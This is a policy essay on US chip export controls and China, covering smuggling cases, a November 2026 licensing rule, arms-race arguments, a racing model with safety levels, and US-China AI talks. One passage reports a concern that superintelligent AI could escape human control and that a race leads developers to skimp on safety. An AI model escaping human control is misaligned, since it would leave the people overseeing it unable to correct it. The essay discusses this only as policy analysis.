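Selling more chips abroad gives Chinese buyers more chances to get them. Sacks played down this risk in June 2025. He said the chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, though people talked as if they could leave "in the back of a briefcase". He thought it was very easy to check that the chips were where they should be.

This is hard to reconcile with Huang's admission to senators in December 2026 that smuggling happens. He said the problem lay with Nvidia's "customers' customers' customer". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said that data centres often leave the computers in boxes for weeks or months. Inspectors who can't open the boxes can't confirm what is in them, even if they know how much a full rack weighs.

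Huang wrote in his prepared statement that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, and has created new compliance jobs. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Warren accused Huang of misleading the public by saying earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He denied lying and said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

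Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, the month of Sacks's remarks, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to see all the boxes. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is also investigating. So far, the case is stronger evidence that large customers are hard to check on than that chips were diverted.

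A stronger example is the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Feith says that if they prove the allegation, this would be the largest export-control case in American history.

Chinese companies can also use American chips over the internet by renting time on computers in other countries, so the chips stay where Washington allowed them to go. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The easy location checks Sacks had in mind would not reveal who was using the chips.

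Dropping the diffusion rule apparently made matters worse. The Biden administration had moved its older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into that rule. Feith argues that when BIS stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could buy servers full of Blackwells, chips that Trump had said China should not have. BIS first said publicly on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

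### The November 2026 rule

BIS brought in new restrictions on 19 November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s, and BIS counts linked data centres as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

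The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment had predicted that if Washington dealt with smuggling one country at a time, smugglers would move, perhaps elsewhere in Asia or to Latin America, and officials might eventually return to something like the diffusion rule. The new rule has no national quotas and exempts sales to American companies in the five countries, but it singles out five friendly countries after the administration had objected to putting such countries in a second tier.

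BIS (2026) described the rule as compatible with promoting American technology around the world. That may be true for American cloud companies, since they can still build in Malaysia and rent to local customers. But Malaysian companies that want their own chips now face the kind of delay that Sacks said would drive buyers to Huawei. Their choice between buying from Huawei, waiting for a licence and renting from an American company will test his argument better than anything that happened in 2025.

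## Do the controls worsen an arms race and block cooperation on safety?

Critics of an AI race make four claims against the controls, often together, though any one could be true without the others. They say that the controls frighten China into building AI faster, and that talk of a race weakens safety rules in the United States. They also say that Chinese resentment blocks talks on dangers that both countries face, and that cutting trade removes one of Beijing's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan.

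These critics also disagree about AI itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that AI much more intelligent than people could escape human control, and that a race makes this more likely because developers in a hurry skimp on safety. The internet-governance scholar Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, calls superintelligence a "fantasy". Mueller sees AI as an information system with mostly civilian uses, and argues that there is no race because there is no finish line. If Mueller is right, the controls are a damaging mistake, and a treaty on superintelligence would also have little point.

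### Do the controls make China speed up?

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds with similar steps, and both end up less safe. Washington may restrict chips mainly to hold back China's armed forces, but Beijing can't be sure of that, and American officials have said they want as large a lead as possible. If a big lead in AI might let one country dominate the other, the cautious response for Beijing is to spend more on AI, which Washington can then cite as proof that the controls were needed. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted the way missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. Each government has to guess how far ahead the other is, and a nervous government will overestimate.

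Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues against the controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He thinks their advocates may have taken a reasonable worry about terrorists misusing AI and applied it to a country whose leading AI developers are civilian companies. In January 2025 he and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had argued in MIT Technology Review that neither the United States nor China could win an AI arms race. In *The New AI Panic*, published in The Atlantic in October 2023, Karen Hao reported that the Commerce Department was considering controls on the most powerful AI models as well as on chips, and that experts expected this to cause more friction with China.

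Supporters of the controls reply that the rivalry began before them. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In December 2019 the Carnegie Endowment published a commentary warning that treating AI as an arms race would make it harder to share data and software, and in 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. The controls could still have made the rivalry worse.

The critics' own evidence weakens the claim that China has responded to the controls by racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026, four years after the first controls, that China did not yet appear intent on such a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The strategy is about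 using AI throughout industry. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore" ways to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise its compute.

In the Transformer article, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese developers would be unwise to bet everything on ever-larger models. If this explanation is right, the chip shortage has so far discouraged the kind of race that critics fear, even while pushing China to make more chips.

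*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage apparently from the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI. In it, he calls the race for global dominance largely a "fiction" and argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. But he also thinks the story could come true if enough people believe it. Evidence that China has not raced yet doesn't refute this warning, because it is about what China may do later.

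### Race talk and safety rules at home

American companies have cited a race with China to argue against regulation since well before the chip controls. Transformer, drawing on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who told senators in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill to require safety tests on powerful models before release, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

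Politicians and lobbyists make similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". An article in the legal publication Lawfare describes lobbyists using the race with China to promote a moratorium on state AI laws.

The effect of this talk about China on regulation is less clear. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California passed a lighter safety law that September. Some people who mention China would presumably oppose regulation anyway.

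The connection to export controls is even weaker. Zuckerberg made his argument four years before the October 2022 rule. Opponents of the controls talk about winning at least as much as supporters do, and in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed both AI regulation and chip sales in the name of American dominance. Anthropic wants strict chip controls and endorsed California's 2025 safety law. Cruz could therefore still make his argument if the controls were lifted.

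### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2017, as Triolo recalls, that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He now thinks caution depends on having a lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, he argued that China's access to chips would determine whether it too had the most powerful models, or only the United States and its allies did. Three months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued more directly from safety that democracies could "spend" part of their lead on learning how their models work before building much stronger ones. He thought well-enforced controls could provide a lead of a year or two. He still opposed selling China powerful chips in his July 2026 policy statement. Boris Babic and Brian Wong complain in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic stresses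 safety at home while Amodei encourages an arms race abroad.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a new model needs twelve months of safety work. A developer with a nine-month lead can do nine months of it and still finish first, while a developer with a three-month lead can do only three. But if the rival is frightened enough to drop six months of its own safety work, the nine-month lead shrinks to three. And if the leader uses the time to start on its next model instead of making this one safe, the lead does not improve safety.

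Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of trade-off mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has an ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't safe, there is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

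In a race between two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader has an advantage *d* and a safety level *s*. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and its chance of a safe victory then equals that level. If it stays behind, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so to stay ahead the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

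In the illustration, where full safety takes twelve months, a nine-month lead is 0.75 and a three-month lead is 0.25. The model then gives these chances of a safe outcome:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Nine months | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Suppose the controls lengthen the lead from three months to nine. If they also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 50% to 75%, but if they quadruple enmity from 0.25 to 1, the chance falls from 100% to 75%. Amodei stresses the longer lead, while his critics stress the greater enmity, which nobody has a good way to measure. Graylin doubts that China would exploit American caution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS".

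Two assumptions in the model favor Amodei's argument. A leader gains nothing by finishing early, so it always spends its spare time on safety, whereas real companies earn money by releasing products sooner. Also, the lead that matters is the gap between the best two teams, whatever their nationality. If both are American and a month or two apart, a longer lead over China does very little for safety unless the companies agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

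The model also raises a problem for the critics. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases when teams know more about one another's abilities, because teams in a close race then know that cutting corners could decide it. The much greater openness that Triolo wants between American and Chinese developers could therefore backfire if enmity stays high.

### The lesson of nuclear non-proliferation

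Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics and technology, supported the controls in a January 2023 essay. According to The Wire China, he has since changed his mind and argued in the New York Times that they have failed. In 2026 he debated the controls with Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology at Biden's National Security Council, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

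Mallaby thinks Washington had to choose in 2022 between countering a powerful Chinese AI industry and preventing the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states. In his view, by treating China as the enemy, it lost the partner it needed to prevent that spread. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb. Mallaby imagines a similar bargain in which the United States and China help other countries get AI, provided nobody publishes dangerous models for anyone to download. But Triolo wants developers to publish their models, so critics of the controls would bring quite different proposals to a negotiation.

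McGuire said the Biden administration had considered joint management but rejected it as far riskier than a large American lead. The administration doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, because Chinese officials saw arms control as a trick that had helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union. McGuire added that China did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992. Mallaby replied that on a recent trip he had found Chinese academics and company leaders seriously debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions.

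McGuire's best example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated quietly with Moscow on these locks because neither wanted a bomb stolen or used without authorisation. Rivals can evidently share safety measures without supplying each other's weapons programmes, which weakens the argument that Washington must sell chips to get an agreement on safety.

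But the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals by 1968, so the treaty mostly restricted other countries. A deal that froze today's positions in AI would leave China behind, and China has little reason to sign one when the United States has promised to keep it as far behind as possible.

Supporters also argue that control of chips could help to enforce a later agreement. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a piece of software, and a country that supplies the chips can cut off a buyer that breaks the rules. Mallaby also relies on this threat when he says that Washington and Beijing could impose limits on everyone else, since most countries need American chips. The threat would work less well against China, especially if China learns to make enough good chips of its own. The two countries would then need to inspect each other's data centres, which takes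 more trust than either has shown.

### Trade and Taiwan

As long as Chinese companies depend on advanced chips from Taiwan, a war there would destroy their own supply. But if American rules have already cut them off, a war would hurt American AI much more than Chinese AI. Triolo writes that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

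Mueller argues more broadly that the controls abandon the open markets that made American technology companies strong, and that they push China towards self-sufficiency. Mueller compares them to American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s, which the government relaxed after companies and civil groups objected. The comparison is a bit loose, since anyone can copy encryption software, while only a few factories can make an advanced AI chip.

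AI chips are also only a small part of what restrains Beijing from invading Taiwan. An invasion could fail, bring war with a nuclear-armed United States, and wreck China's trade. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and Taiwan still sells China many chips that the controls don't cover. Selling China more Nvidia chips wouldn't restore much dependence while Beijing discourages companies from buying them.

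Triolo's scenario depends on Chinese leaders thinking AGI would be decisive. Transformer's evidence suggests that they see AI more like electricity, a technology that improves many industries. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The Taiwan argument is therefore mostly about a disaster that is unlikely but so large that a modest increase in the risk would matter.

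### What the two governments have agreed

Triolo says American policy has blocked progress towards international rules for AI safety. Washington's blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend conferences, and hostile language weakens the position of people in China who want safeguards. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

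The diplomatic record is more mixed. China signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, about two weeks after BIS had tightened the chip rules. That month Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. No second round followed under Biden. The Geneva meeting is the clearest sign that the controls hindered cooperation, though China may have complained partly in the hope of getting a concession.

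In November 2024 Biden and Xi said that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser and a leading advocate of the chip controls, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He still favours talking to China while competing with it. In December BIS tightened the controls again. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, China signed a declaration on AI that the United States refused to sign, so Chinese resentment of the controls was not the only obstacle to cooperation.

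Washington agreed in December 2025 to license the H200, but cooperation did not follow quickly. Talks on AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, despite American accusations of AI theft, the two governments proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set it up (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

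Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) notes that the United States had tightened controls on chip exports just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

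The two governments announced more on AI in the year after the US loosened its chip rules than in the three years before, but too much else changed to attribute this to the rules. Trump and Xi had a trade truce to protect, and AI models had become much better at hacking, which gave both governments a more urgent reason to talk. Hardly any H200s reached China, so the concession was small in practice. Better relations overall could have led to both the licences and the talks. Agreements also followed tighter rules in 2023 and 2026, but that doesn't show that tightening helps either. Nobody can separate these causes with only a handful of meetings and no comparable period in which only the chip rules differed.

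It is also too early to know how much the two governments have cooperated. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements about the warning channel left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert.
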